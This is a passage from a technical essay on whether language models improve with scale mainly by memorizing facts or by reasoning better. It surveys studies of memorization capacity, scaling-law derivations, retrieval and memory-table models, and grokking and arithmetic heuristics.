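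The researchers counted only the loss on the names and details in each sentence. A model that gives all of a person's details a probability of 1 has stored the full 47.6 bits. If its loss on them is 10 bits, it has stored 37.6 bits. The model's capacity is the total number of bits stored for everyone, including those for the names, divided by the number of parameters.

One study tested how well models with 1 million to 500 million parameters memorized facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The network's depth and width made little difference. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could use the stored facts to answer most questions about the other half.

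*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models could store by training them on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. A model could beat chance only by memorizing. As the researchers added strings, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. These models had only 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

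Models reach these limits only when facts are repeated many times in training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times. It fell by a further factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training text described other people, most of whom appeared only once. Starting each useful biography with a special token reduced this factor to 2, because the model learned which text to memorize.

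Morris and colleagues trained each model on about 2 billion strings, counting repeats, so each string in a collection of 4 million appeared about 500 times. The model they tracked most closely stored about four fifths as much from this collection as from smaller ones, and just over half as much from a collection of 8 million, in which each string appeared about 250 times.

Nobody has established why one experiment gives 2 bits and the other 3.6. Morris and colleagues attribute the lower figure to quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss and used quantization only as a further test, in which 8-bit parameters stored as much as 16-bit ones. One likely reason is that a model trained on biographies also uses capacity, which the count leaves out, to learn English sentences and connect each detail to the right name, whatever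 the wording. Repetition may also contribute. A model with 7 million parameters can store only about 36,000 random strings, and when it trains on that many, it sees each one more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that longer training would increase their figure much, though.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method to measure how many random labels a model could memorize, and found a capacity of only 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity therefore depends on what a model has to store as well as on its size.

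### What 7 billion parameters can hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the details of about 294 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this capacity also exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They estimate that these texts contain at most 20.5 billion words, which implies less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Storing the texts word for word would take several times as many bits, even at Shannon's lowest estimate of the entropy of English.

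*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes work by Lu and colleagues that gives a much lower estimate of capacity. They calculated that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The smaller number of repetitions can explain only part of the difference, since it only halved capacity in the biography experiments.

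On either estimate, a model can't store its whole training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for only 0.002 bits per token.

Facts could still explain more than a tiny part of the improvement in loss, because a stored fact lowers the loss every time it comes up. Suppose a model fills its 14 billion bits with facts that each appear 1,000 times in a text of 15 trillion tokens. If each fact saves its full number of bits at every appearance, the total saving is 14 trillion bits, or 0.65 nats per token. That is more than twice the highest estimate of Chinchilla's gap above the floor. If each fact appears only ten times, the saving is 0.0065 nats per token. So whether stored facts explain most of a model's progress or hardly any of it depends on how often the facts come up,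 which the capacity measurements don't show.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web pages. Once the pages contained more information than a model could hold, it memorized less about individual passages and started to predict new text better. The researchers suggest that the model could no longer store passages separately and had to find what they had in common.

They call this change a shift from memorization to generalization, but it isn't necessarily a shift from facts to reasoning. They count as memorized only the information a model contains about a passage beyond what a reference model, trained on much more text, would contain. Storing the fact that Paris is the capital of France therefore counts as generalization, because so many web pages mention it that the reference model would contain it too.

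### Why rare facts produce a smooth scaling law

To see how the frequencies of facts affect the loss, rank all facts from the commonest to the rarest. Suppose that a share p(k) of tokens calls for the fact with rank k, where

p(k) = c · k^−(1+a)

Here a is a positive number, and c makes the shares add up to 1. Word frequencies follow a similar rule, known as Zipf's law. Let each missing fact add Δ nats to the loss whenever a token calls for it. A model that has learned the n commonest facts pays this penalty for all the others:

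excess loss = Δ · c · Σ k^−(1+a), summed over all k > n

For large n, the sum is close to the integral of k^−(1+a) from n to infinity, which is n^−a / a. Therefore

excess loss ≈ (Δ · c / a) · n^−a

If every fact takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−a, which is the form of the size penalty in the Chinchilla scaling law. A model that only memorized facts could therefore produce the smooth curve that researchers observe.

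In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed an even simpler learner, a table that records the label of each item it sees and fails on every new item. After D examples, the table has probably seen the items whose frequency is above about 1/D. Setting the frequency p(n) equal to 1/D makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), so the error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)), which is also a power law, even though the table cannot generalize.

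The derivation works just as well for skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to "quanta", indivisible units that a model either has or hasn't learned, such as facts, algorithms or other basic skills. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes both Hutter's and Michaud's derivations as based on memorization, but the algebra doesn't require memorization. If item k is the ability to add two-digit numbers, p(k) is the share of tokens that call for such a sum, and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

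If one item in ten is a skill at every rank and the rest are facts, skills account for a tenth of the excess loss at every model size. If nine items in ten are skills, they account for nine tenths, but the curve of total excess loss stays the same. We therefore can't tell from its shape whether models improve by learning facts or by learning to reason.

Michaud and colleagues showed that skills alone can produce such a curve. They trained small networks on 500 tasks whose frequencies followed the rule above. For each task, a network received 100 random bits and had to compute whether three particular bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. Memorizing the answers would not have worked, because the same 100 bits almost never occur twice. The networks learned each task fairly suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly.

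The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a model with 19 million parameters already predicted well, and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. One group consisted of tokens that continued a number sequence. Group size fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, and the difference is within the estimated error of at least 0.2.

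On most tokens, however, larger models improved gradually, and Michaud and colleagues think the assumption of indivisible units is probably their riskiest. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their theory and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original theory usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. Correcting the theory's account of how networks learn quanta wouldn't by itself reveal which quanta are facts.

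Size may help with rare skills for much the same reason it helps with rare facts. Huang and colleagues found that small models partly learn a rare task when they see an example of it, but updates for common tasks overwrite this progress before the next example arrives. In larger models, the common tasks interfere less, so progress on rare tasks can accumulate. Similar interference might explain why unrelated biographies made Allen-Zhu and Li's models learn so much less.

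### Models that keep facts elsewhere

If a model uses many of its parameters to store facts, it should need fewer of them when it can look the facts up. DeepMind's RETRO (2021), an early test of this idea, could draw on passages from a database of trillions of tokens as it predicted a text. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) cites RETRO as evidence that looking text up makes models more accurate about facts. But a retrieved passage may also contain an argument, a worked solution or even the sentence that the model has to predict, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to facts.

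Later designs store knowledge in additional parameters. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) adds a large memory bank to a main model, which fetches only a small part of the bank for each text. Training updates the parameters at the deepest of the bank's four levels 65,536 times less often than those of the main model, and mostly on texts about similar subjects, which protects obscure facts from being overwritten. Performance rose with the size of the bank in every arrangement the researchers tested, so rare knowledge seems to be worth storing even when the main model stays the same size.

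*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, describes Engram, a memory table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens. The researchers varied how they divided a fixed budget between the table and the parts of the network that compute, and a mixture worked best. If better prediction required only stored associations, putting more of the budget into the table should have kept helping.

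A 27-billion-parameter version of Engram outperformed a model without its lookup table that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The researchers' analysis suggests that the network's early layers no longer had to reconstruct fixed information, which left more of the network for complex reasoning. Adding a store of facts may therefore lower the loss partly by improving reasoning, so the total gain doesn't measure only what the facts contribute.

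### Removing memorized text from a model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove what a trained model had memorized. They looked at how sharply the loss curves upward when the parameters change in a given direction. A change in a direction the model uses for many texts strongly affects the average loss. A change in a direction it uses only to recite one passage spoils that passage but hardly affects the average. They therefore removed the directions with the least average curvature from parts of three layers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model.

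Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of training passages that it had memorized. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Share of the original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
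| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning relies much less than factual recall on the parts of the model that Merullo and colleagues removed. Removing them also hurt recall of rare facts the most. Accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed.

The edit reduced mathematical performance even more than factual recall. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. A model of this size may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with directions that it uses for little else. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so we can't treat everything the edit removed as memorized fact.

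The edit raised the model's loss on a separate collection of texts by 0.18 nats per token. This nearly erased its advantage over an unedited 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, whose loss was 0.20 nats higher than the larger model's before the edit. The increase is weak evidence that the advantage consisted almost entirely of memorized material, because damaging a trained network almost always raises its loss, and this edit also damaged arithmetic while leaving most factual recall intact. Comparing the edited model with the smaller one on reasoning tests would be more informative. If the edited model did much better despite having almost the same loss, its additional size must have provided more than memorized text.

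### A claimed ceiling on knowledge

Marín, by contrast, concluded that knowledge hardly improves beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters. Marín tested two older families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On 250 multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, although the loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1. On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

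The knowledge questions came from the mathematics sections of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Many questions about abstract algebra or college mathematics require calculation or proof as well as recall. Each question had four possible answers, and every model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the results can't show at what size the models' knowledge stops growing.

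The results are also inconsistent. In another experiment, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before the researcher altered them, and the paper doesn't explain why these scores are so much higher than 19–20%. They correspond to 8 and 7 correct answers out of 16, so the experiment may have used very few questions.

Marín ran the tests in January 2024 and cautions that the findings may not apply to other models. Results that Allen-Zhu and Li cite for Meta's Llama models contradict a general ceiling at 1 or 2 billion parameters. On a test of world knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 48.9% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 63.6%. Marín's study still illustrates that a model's loss on a set of questions can fall considerably without the model answering more of them correctly.

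### What share of the improvement comes from facts

Facts almost certainly account for some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. In the biography experiments, the amount a model could store grew in proportion to its size, and enlarging a separate memory improved performance. But larger models also learned rare tasks that smaller ones missed, and Engram worked best when a good part of the network's parameters was left for computation. These results don't establish a percentage, and there may be no single correct one, because reasoning itself uses memorized facts, as when someone uses 7 × 8 to work out 57 × 8.

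Researchers could narrow the range by taking new text, marking the tokens that depend on a particular fact, and stating that fact earlier in the passage. If a passage says that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, a small model no longer needs to have memorized his birthplace to predict "Tupelo" later on. The resulting drop in a large model's advantage over the small one would roughly measure how much it gained by knowing more facts. The measure would be rough because a large model may also make better use of a fact it reads.

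The remaining advantage would include better grammar, style, and reasoning. Even if this advantage were very small, the difference in reasoning could still be large, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on a difficult inference.

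## Whether reasoning improves as prediction error falls

A larger model could know about more subjects than a smaller one without reasoning about them any better. People who expect this say that scale adds breadth, the range of facts and tasks a model can handle, but not depth, the difficulty of the inferences it can make. We can't tell from the average loss which has grown, because a model can gain an important kind of inference while its average loss barely changes.

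### How little a rare inference changes the loss

Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on a certain inference, and that the probability a model gives to the correct token rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on each of these tokens falls by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the improvement is

2.2 / 100,000 = 0.000022 nats per token

In Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the scaling law, Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 nats above the floor, a gap equal to about 7,000 improvements of this size.

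Such a small change is also hard to measure. If two models' losses on the same token typically differ by 0.5 nats for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 2 billion tokens of test text to get a standard error half as large as the improvement. A hundred questions that require the inference would be enough to show the improvement.

A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 million examples of the inference, which is plenty for a model to learn from. But as with the rare superhuman skill discussed above, learning more common patterns lowers the average loss faster, so the model is unlikely to learn the inference early in training.

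### Larger models as less noisy ones

nost formed the view that scale mostly removes noise by reading tens of thousands of samples, many of them from a bot on the blogging site Tumblr. nost moved the bot from a model with 774 million weights to one with 6.1 billion, in three steps. Each new model seemed barely better than the last. Over several steps the text made sense for longer before it broke down, but nost couldn't name anything the bot had newly learned to do. Even GPT-3 wrote a summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and is later alive in a hospital wing.

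nost also tried to show that small models know more than they seem to. OpenAI had reported that small models answered "George Washington" whichever president they were asked about, and that models needed about 3 billion weights to understand the order. nost gave several GPT models a list of presidents with their dates, and looked at the probabilities for each new name. Where a small model's first guess was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten. Scale had moved the right answer up the ranking. This is a test of recall, though, and reasoning may behave differently.

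nost also argues that tests exaggerate the benefit of size, because larger models are better at inferring the task from a prompt. janus had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate a French sentence without seeing examples first, it often hadn't attempted a translation, and might instead produce an empty line or another French phrase. A translation score can therefore rise because the model recognizes the task more often, even if its French hasn't improved.

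nost retracted part of the draft in notes added at publication. nost had overlooked a method of training the prompt itself, which made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. nost had also claimed that sudden improvements were very rare, without knowing about the jumps in BIG-Bench's early results. A reader later added that Google's PaLM, with about 500 billion weights, seemed to improve suddenly on around a quarter of the BIG-Bench tasks.

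These jumps don't refute the idea of noise removal, because greater reliability can itself produce them. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and that one wrong step spoils the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p^20:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
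| 99% | 82% |

If errors are independent and never corrected, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step has an even chance of solving a problem of about 7 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance with 69 steps. Each step is one it could already do, but the model can now solve problems that were out of its reach, which most people would call a gain in depth. *How scaling changes model behavior*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, similarly suggests that small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable, because a hard problem may depend on the last few tokens a model still gets wrong.

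nost had expected larger models to produce more convincing imitations of abstract reasoning, and thought that little would come of it. Later base models count against this. For *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, researchers trained two ordinary models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both used 3.8 billion weights for each token, but one had 4.1 billion in total and the other 26.7 billion, divided into sections that the model uses selectively. The larger total reduced the loss from 1.768 to 1.634 nats per token. Accuracy on school word problems rose from 35.5% to 58.4%, and on competition mathematics from 15.2% to 28.3%. The smaller model already solved some problems of both kinds, so nost may have been right that larger models mainly get more reliable, but a good deal came of it.

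Current assistants have achieved far more, but their achievements are harder to use as evidence. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that since GPT-3, "scaling" has meant more parameters, more computation, more or better data, and most recently more reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning. The scaling laws for loss cover only model size and the amount of text from a fixed source.

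### Gwern's argument about the last bits

Gwern argued the opposite in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. A model that guesses at random among 256 possible characters has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings the loss down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3 bits, and at about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense.

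From this point, mistakes that any reader would notice hardly affect the loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't match pronouns to names has to choose between "he" and "she" at random, which adds 1 bit of loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so the loss rises by only 0.014 bits per character. Gwern estimated that mistakes such as describing a living character as dead ten sentences later add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that once a model has learned all the easy associations, it can improve further only by understanding what the text is about.

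Gwern argued that with enough data, memorizing answers instead of learning to reason would take up too much space in a model. He guessed that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method of addition. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, so a table of sums soon takes up more space than the method. He expected models to switch to the method after enough examples.

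He compared the last bits of prediction error to the decisions in a person's life. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it, but a single bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. A small average improvement matters a great deal if it affects decisions with serious consequences.

This argument is weak where it assumes that easy patterns run out. Gwern listed this among his reasons for doubt, imagining a model that keeps absorbing facts without learning to think. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes scaling laws to the structure of natural data, which contains many progressively rarer features. If so, the patterns left to learn late in training are rare but don't necessarily require reasoning. The birthplace of a forgotten footballer is as rare as many difficult inferences. Sums are a favourable example for Gwern because, unlike birthplaces, they all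 follow from a short rule.

Gwern also suggested a threshold. He wrote that people can predict English at about 0.7 bits per character, and that if a model predicted every text as well as a person could, it would be hard to deny that it understood everything. Matching people on average would not be enough, because even the smallest GPT-2, which understood far less than people do, beat them on average in one of Shlegeris and colleagues' experiments.

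### Planting rare tasks in the training text

To find out what larger models learn that smaller ones don't, Huang and colleagues invented two tasks that ordinary text doesn't contain. They picked 100 tokens at random. In one task the tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to predict how two of them compared. In the other it had to predict the result of adding two of them as if they were hours on a clock. The researchers put half of each task's 10,000 pairs into the training text and kept the other half for testing, so a model that only memorized its examples would fail.

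They trained models on up to 210 billion tokens, in batches of about 4 million. The most common version of a task appeared about 1,000 times per batch and the rarest once every ten batches. An inference needed by one token in 100,000 would appear about 40 times per batch, well within this range. Larger models learned rarer tasks and also got the unseen pairs right. On the clock task, some models memorized their examples and later started to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. This happened only in the larger models that trained on the task often.

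Models also learned the comparison task less well when Huang and colleagues added 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one per batch, although the total was the same. Interference from ordinary text was clear in a model with 20 million weights and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

In a simplified network, the researchers could prove in what order things are learned. Each task consists of features of different sizes, and the value of a feature is

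value = frequency of the task × size of the feature

A network with room for N features does best by keeping the N most valuable. Suppose a common task makes up 10% of the examples and has features of size 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Its features are worth 0.1, 0.025, 0.011 and so on. A rare task makes up 0.1% of the examples, so its largest feature, also of size 1, is worth 0.001. The network learns nine features of the common task before it learns anything about the rare one. Training small networks for ten times as long didn't help.

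This is good evidence against the claim that scale only removes noise, because on some tasks small models never began to learn. But the larger models mostly gained breadth. The researchers varied how often a task appeared in the language models' training, but they varied task complexity only in the simplified networks. Both tasks also take a single step. The largest model had 4 billion weights, so the results may not hold for models a hundred times larger. Huang and colleagues note that adding more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

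### Knowledge needs size and code needs text

Adding parameters may also improve different abilities than adding training text does. The computation needed to train a model is roughly 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens), so with a fixed amount of computation, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best balance between parameters and text at nine fixed amounts of computation, using models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured the loss on correct answers in 19 collections of knowledge questions and programming tasks.

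For knowledge questions, the best model was larger, and trained on less text, than the usual scaling law recommends. For code, it was smaller and trained on more text. This difference might have arisen because 58% of the training text was rich in facts and only 20% contained code, so the researchers varied these shares at the smallest compute budget. Knowledge still required a larger model than code when each made up the same share of the text. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

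If reasoning behaves like code, people who enlarge a model without giving it more text will mostly see its knowledge grow, and may conclude that scale adds only knowledge. Training a smaller model for longer might give the opposite impression. The loss also depends on which text researchers use to measure it. When Roberts and colleagues put more code into the training text, the loss on code fell, but the loss on web pages rose. At the smallest compute budget, the choice of test text changed the recommended model size by more than 30%.

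The researchers acknowledge that code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. Programming also requires remembering function names, and a model can predict much of a program from its formatting and repetition. The loss measures how well a model predicts someone else's solution, and a model with a low loss may still write programs that fail.

### What happened when a model could look phrases up

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* gives detailed scores that show where Engram's lookup table helped. The researchers replaced some sections of the 26.7-billion-parameter model described above with a table of 5.7 billion parameters, keeping the total size and the training text the same.

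| Measure | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text (nats per token) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Facts about particular people and things (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% |

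The loss fell by only 0.012 nats, yet accuracy on the varied reasoning tasks rose by five percentage points, more than on either test of plain facts. The researchers attribute this to the table, which can supply the meaning of a familiar phrase in an early layer, leaving more layers for reasoning. An ordinary model needs about six layers to work out whom "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to. The first layers represent only Wales, later ones a royal title, and the sixth Diana herself. Consistent with this explanation, the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it.

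Another comparison tested whether models with equal loss have equal ability. The researchers took a version of the Engram model from earlier in its training, when its loss matched the ordinary model's final loss of 1.63, and gave both models the same further training on long texts. The Engram model then scored 97.0% on finding several items hidden in a long text, while the ordinary model scored 84.2%. On following a chain of variables that refer to one another, they scored 87.2% and 77.0%. The two were about level on some other long-text tests.

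Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of three percentage points means solving five more problems. When the researchers enlarged the table to 18.5 billion parameters, most scores rose further, but the programming score fell back to 38.4%, which they attribute to too little training. The table stores sequences of only two or three tokens, so it can hold names and set phrases but not most facts. This may be why the scores on plain facts rose so little.

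### A small reasoning core

Karpathy goes further than Engram, suggesting that a model could be very capable without remembering much chemistry. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, calls such a model a "cognitive core". It would be small enough to run on a phone, and it would use its parameters for reasoning and look up any fact it needed. In favour of the idea, he notes that small models have improved enormously. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, while a recent Gemma model with 3 billion scores about 65%.

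One reason is that developers can train a small model on a large model's probabilities. After "one plus one is", a passage of text gives a single correct token, but a large model also shows how likely "2" is compared with "two". The small model gets much more information from each example, but someone has to train the large model first. MMLU partly tests knowledge, so the higher score doesn't show that anyone has separated reasoning from facts.

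Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be completely separated from remembered cases. People learn a technique from particular cases and can apply it generally only after much practice. A model's ability to use a technique may depend on the cases it remembers, so removing them would remove the technique. He adds that a small model may lack room for broad concepts. He cites Anthropic research in which a small model had a recognizable pattern of activity for dogs, while a larger one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet".

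Looking things up doesn't fully make up for missing knowledge either, because a person who has never heard of a theorem won't think to search for it.

The experiments support part of this objection. Huang and colleagues found that a model learns the general rule only if it retains something from one example until the next arrives, so memory seems to help produce reasoning. But the model may not need to keep the examples afterwards, just as mathematicians forget most of the exercises they learned from. When Merullo and colleagues removed much of a model's memorized text, its logical reasoning stayed almost intact but its mathematics got much worse. Whether a small core is possible may therefore depend on the kind of reasoning.

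### An experiment to separate breadth from depth

Researchers could extend the planted tasks by varying the number of steps as well as the frequency. A problem might read, "Tavi is older than Bren, and Bren is older than Osk. Who is oldest?" Because the names are invented and the passage contains all the facts, knowing more about the world doesn't help a model answer. Researchers would mix problems of one to eight steps into ordinary training text, with each length at several frequencies, and hold back some problems of every length for testing.

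They would then train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, choosing some combinations that reach the same overall loss. They would need to treat the number of layers separately, because it limits how many steps a model can carry out before it writes anything. Huang and colleagues gave all but their smallest model 16 layers, so the differences in size among those models came from width. Before the test, they would give every model the same brief training on the question format, which would remove most of the advantage larger models have in inferring the task from a prompt.

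If larger models solved rarer problems but none with more steps, scale would have added breadth. If they also solved longer problems, the researchers could measure each model's single-step accuracy and use the p^k rule to predict its success on k steps. If the predictions held at every size, reliability would explain the gain, as nost's account implies. Gwern's account would gain support if large models, but not small ones, solved long problems much more often than predicted, even when such problems were common in training. Comparing models with equal loss would show how much this difference depends on the loss itself and how much on the balance between parameters and training text.

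## Whether training finds shortcuts or general procedures

A model that solves a five-step problem may be following a procedure that would solve any problem of that kind, or it may be combining many heuristics, rules that work on common cases but not on every case. The difference affects whether models can exceed human level, because heuristics learned from human text may fail on the unfamiliar problems that discovery involves.

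### What each step of training rewards

Suppose a model has to complete "226 − 68 =" and has learned only that the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its loss is 6.9 nats. If it learns to estimate that the answer lies between 150 and 180, 31 candidates remain and the loss falls to 3.4 nats. If it also learns to work out the last digit, only 158, 168 and 178 remain and the loss falls to 1.1 nats. Each rule lowers the loss as soon as the model learns it, whichever it learns first.

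Subtracting column by column would give the exact answer for numbers of any length. But like code-breaking in Christiano's game, this method may not help until several parts work together, so gradient descent may never learn it. Common cases also influence the weights most. Once a collection of heuristics handles most of the sums people write, a general method would reduce the loss only slightly further.

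On the other hand, a general method can take up less of a network than a long list of answers, as Gwern argued about addition. Developers often train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient keeps restoring it. If two mechanisms in a network produce the same answers, weight decay favours the one that needs less total weight. Limited capacity may have a similar effect, as when Morris and colleagues' models started to generalize after they ran out of room to memorize.

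### An exact algorithm in a small network

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers on this clock. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it got nearly all the others right too.

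By examining the weights, the researchers worked out how. The network places each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the point by its sine and cosine. It then combines the points for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The result is the point for a + b. Numbers wrap around automatically because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and gives each possible answer c roughly this score:

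score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the five circles

For the right answer, every cosine is 1, so the score is 5. With a single circle and k = 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. With the five circles, it scores −2.0. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

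They also tracked how the algorithm developed by removing the five frequencies at different points in training and measuring the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the removal made little difference because the network was relying on memorized answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it raised the loss more and more, although the network was still failing on new pairs. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay cleared away the memorized answers and performance on new pairs jumped. The algorithm had therefore developed gradually, well before it showed in the test results. This weakens the argument that gradient descent can't assemble a general method, since a faint version of a circle presumably already helps a little.

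However, the training conditions favoured generalization. The network had only one task and was trained on the same examples thousands of times, and it never generalized without weight decay or a similar constraint. A language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to different mechanisms, even for this one task.

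### Many narrow rules in a language model

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table.

The researchers gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's output with its output for a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and checked whether the right answer became less likely. The 8-billion-parameter model produces the answer in the second half of its layers, where about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough.

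Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers. One in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when it is even, and often supply information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

A simplified version shows how such rules can add up to 158. Suppose all 1,000 possible answers start with equal scores, and each of three rules adds 5 to the scores of the answers that fit it:

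- The answer lies between 150 and 180, judging by the rough sizes of 226 and 68.
- The answer ends in 8, judging by the last digits, 6 and 8.
- The answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, because 226 leaves 1 and 68 leaves 2.

Only 158 fits all three rules. When the model converts scores to probabilities, 158 gets 76% and every other answer gets less than 1%. If the first rule does not activate, 158 ties with 33 other answers and its probability drops to 3%.

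The real model has many overlapping rules, so it depends less on any one of them. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognizable type of heuristic. On sums that fitted a given type, switching off all of its neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The effect on other sums was smaller. More neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But together, the neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score on the sums it got wrong.

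Heuristics also explained the results throughout training. In Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers published intermediate versions, they already produced most of the correct answers at the earliest stage when the model was good at arithmetic. The researchers found no other method that came before the heuristics or later replaced them, and the model did not change late in training from memory to an algorithm, as the small network had.

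The two studies differ less than they first seem to. If the three rules above never failed, they would give the right answer to every subtraction in their range, and the small network's circles are themselves a way of keeping track of remainders. The language model's rules fall short because they are unreliable and don't extend to longer numbers. The test also gave the model little chance to use another method. Llama 3 takes in each number below 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't get the digits separately, and it had to answer without writing out any working.

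### Mechanisms that researchers can miss

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they could only recognize types of heuristics that people had already thought of. An apparent collection of odd rules might therefore be an algorithm that nobody has recognized. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes such a case in small networks that learn modular multiplication. Earlier analyses had found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly method than the one networks use for addition. The paper attributes the seeming disorder to the use of an analysis designed for addition. An analysis suited to multiplication finds that a few frequencies stand out and that the network converts multiplication into addition.

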